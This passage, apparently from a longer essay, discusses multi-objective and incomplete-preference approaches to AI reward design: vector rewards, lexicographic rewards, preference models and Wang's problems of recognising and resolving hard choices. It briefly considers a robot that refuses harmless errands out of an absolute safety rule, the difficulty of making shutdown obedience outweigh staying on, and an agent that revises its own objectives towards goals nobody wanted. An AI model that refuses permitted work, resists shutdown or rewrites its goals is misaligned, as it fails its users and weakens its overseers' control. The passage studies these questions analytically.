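A more direct approach is to keep the objectives separate from the start. In a 2022 reply to "Reward is enough", a paper by Sutton and others, the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single reward isn't enough for safety-critical tasks because it can encourage unsafe behaviour. With a vector reward, the agent receives one number for each objective, and the developer doesn't have to combine them before training. Some developers already collect the data for this by asking raters about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Each question is narrower, but raters must answer several, and their answers don't determine how to trade one objective off against another.

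In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) considered a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. They proved that such a reward can rank every policy in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

Suppose a delivery robot can serve the north of a town, which is worth 10 to the north and nothing to the south, or serve the south, with the values reversed. The designer wants the worse-off district to do as well as possible. Tossing a coin before each delivery gives both districts an average of 5, so it is better than always serving one of them. But under a single reward, the coin-tossing policy's value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it can't be higher than both.

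Skalse and Abate's theorem also shows that, apart from special cases, a single reward cannot represent the goals of giving one objective strict priority, counting how many objectives reach a minimum level, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a limit. The taxi firm's goal of the fastest service within a safety margin is of this last kind.

However, none of these goals involves incomparable outcomes, because each ranks every pair of policies. The goal of helping the worse-off district even gives each policy a single number, its value to whichever district does worse. The theorem counts against Sutton's hypothesis but not against completeness, because it shows only that a ranking of whole policies may not break down into rewards for individual steps.

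Lexicographic rewards also rank every pair, but they drop continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when a single outcome is so bad that no gain could justify any chance of it. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected utility if the agent avoids it. The agent compares policies on the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Under mild conditions, some best policy never acts at random and is best from every starting point. Neither property is guaranteed when a designer maximises one objective subject to a limit on another.

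Strict priority suits few goals. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, since driving always risks a fatal accident. They think an instruction to shut down is a better candidate for strict priority because it is clear what counts as obeying. With a single reward, the bonus for obeying would have to exceed everything the robot could gain by staying on, and that amount grows with the number of tasks it could complete. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives people would never trade off may be uncommon in practice.

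General preference models drop transitivity instead. They predict how likely people are to prefer one reply to another directly from the pair, without first scoring each reply, so they can represent cyclic votes. Drago and colleagues describe two examples. Rémi Munos and colleagues (2024) train the chatbot towards a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of replies that no other reply beats on average. Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent each reply by several numbers and predict preferences from those. Such a model could place three replies around a circle and predict that each beats the next.

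Such a model can fit the votes that the Bradley–Terry model could not fit at the start, when raters preferred A+ to A 90 per cent of the time but split evenly between B and each of them. Any mixture containing A loses on average to A+, so no equilibrium includes A, but every mixture of A+ and B is an equilibrium. Sen's rule for choosing from an incomplete ranking gives the same result. The model can therefore fit some of the effects of incomparability, but it doesn't record incomparability itself, because it stores an even split as 50 per cent whether raters found the replies equal, couldn't compare them or disagreed with each other.

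| Method | What it gives up | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vector rewards | Completeness | Which of the remaining policies to use |
| Lexicographic rewards | Continuity | Which objective comes first |
| General preference models | Transitivity | Which mixture to use if several are equally good |
| Four-answer model | Completeness and a convex loss | How many objectives to assume, and which of the remaining policies to use |

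Of the four methods in the table, only vector rewards and the four-answer model can leave a pair unranked. The other two are useful for strict safety rules or cyclic votes, but they do little for a developer worried about incomparable values.

### Recognising a hard choice

An agent can leave options unranked without identifying them as incomparable. The philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this the identification problem. (Wang uses "incommensurable" for options that are incomparable in the sense used here.) An agent that maximises a weighted sum never identifies two options as incomparable. An agent with a vector reward typically discards every option that is worse than another on all counts and keeps the rest, which engineers call the Pareto front.

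Wang objects that options can be on the front for different reasons. If the objectives were saving lives and enjoying dessert, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it, but nobody finds that choice hard. A shopper may also be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles are on the front, and they would also be on it if the shopper couldn't compare them. The front shows that the objectives conflict, but not whether the conflict leaves open which option is better.

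An agent's uncertainty about what to do doesn't identify hard choices either. A model might give two actions equal probability because it rates them equally good, lacks information or can't rank them.

The four-answer model avoids part of this objection, because its training data record "equal" and "incomparable" separately and a large enough gain can outweigh a small loss. A developer could keep the trained model and use it to flag pairs that a person probably couldn't compare. But the distinction between "equal" and "incomparable" is lost if the developer uses the model only to produce a Pareto front.

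Wang doubts that most raters could supply the right labels, because distinguishing incomparability from indifference or uncertainty takes careful conceptual thought. This seems too pessimistic about indifference, since Nielsen and Rigotti's participants almost never answered "don't know" when they compared a gamble with itself. The gambles with hidden payments showed that separating conflict from uncertainty is harder.

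Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, and having it treat a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. This is a multi-utility representation with reward models as the utility functions, and it passes the small-improvement test as long as the improvement is too small to make the rankings match.

Wang presents the idea as a philosophical sketch and hasn't tested it. One obstacle is that reward models trained on the same data can disagree because there was too little of it. More data would remove that disagreement, but not disagreement that arises because several weights are equally acceptable. A developer would therefore need to choose the weights deliberately instead of training several models and hoping that their differences reflect people's values.

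### Picking an option without ranking it

An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to do something, and Wang calls this the resolution problem. His example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. A person in that position can think about what kind of life to lead, change their priorities and form a new preference. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this, because people still design the process that changes an agent's objectives.

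An agent can instead hand the choice to a person or pick arbitrarily. Handing it over works for a chatbot giving career advice, since the user can make the decision and has to live with it. Doing so would be dangerous in a car that needed an answer within half a second. Wang also considers letting an agent revise its own objectives, but warns that it might pursue goals nobody wanted and that its decisions would be harder to explain. He does not decide whether the benefits would justify these drawbacks.

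Defenders of a single scale can reply that the argument from action also applies to machines. Whatever theory it is built on, a deployed system picks one action. Picking is enough for their argument, because someone can write down a reward under which that action was best, as they can for any fixed rule about what to do.

The reply is correct, but a designer must already know what the system will do to write down that reward, so it doesn't help them decide how to train the system. Skalse and Abate also stress that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too.

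Whether picking brings back the single scale depends on how the system picks. If it always breaks deadlocks by an equally weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, it chooses A+ over B every time, and its choices again follow a full ranking. Training on that sum from the start would have been simpler.

If the system tosses a coin whenever its reward models disagree, it chooses A+ over A every time, but chooses evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. No fixed scores reproduce these choices, even with coin tosses to break ties, for the same reason that none fitted the raters' votes on these replies. A system that keeps its current option unless another is better under every weight doesn't fit a single scale either. It would swap A for A+, but keep B when offered A+ and keep A+ when offered B.

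So a machine can act without ranking every pair, and an observer could detect this by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the choice changes. Single-reward training doesn't rule this out. Developers often find the policies on a Pareto front by running such training many times with different weights. Each run uses a scale, but the finished system doesn't have to treat any one of those scales as correct.

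When a system picks arbitrarily, two users who ask the same question may get different advice, which is hard to defend if one of them is worse off as a result. A system that makes a series of choices must also keep track of the options it has turned down, or it may end up with something worse than one of them. A fixed rule is more predictable, and its designers can publish it and take responsibility for it.

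Wang describes research on liver transplants that combines the two approaches. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but longer journeys put the organs at risk. The researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distances, discarded the rules that did worse than another on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule ranks every patient for every liver, so daily decisions use one scale. But the researchers didn't have to find a correct exchange rate between deaths and fairness, and policymakers would know that they were choosing one.
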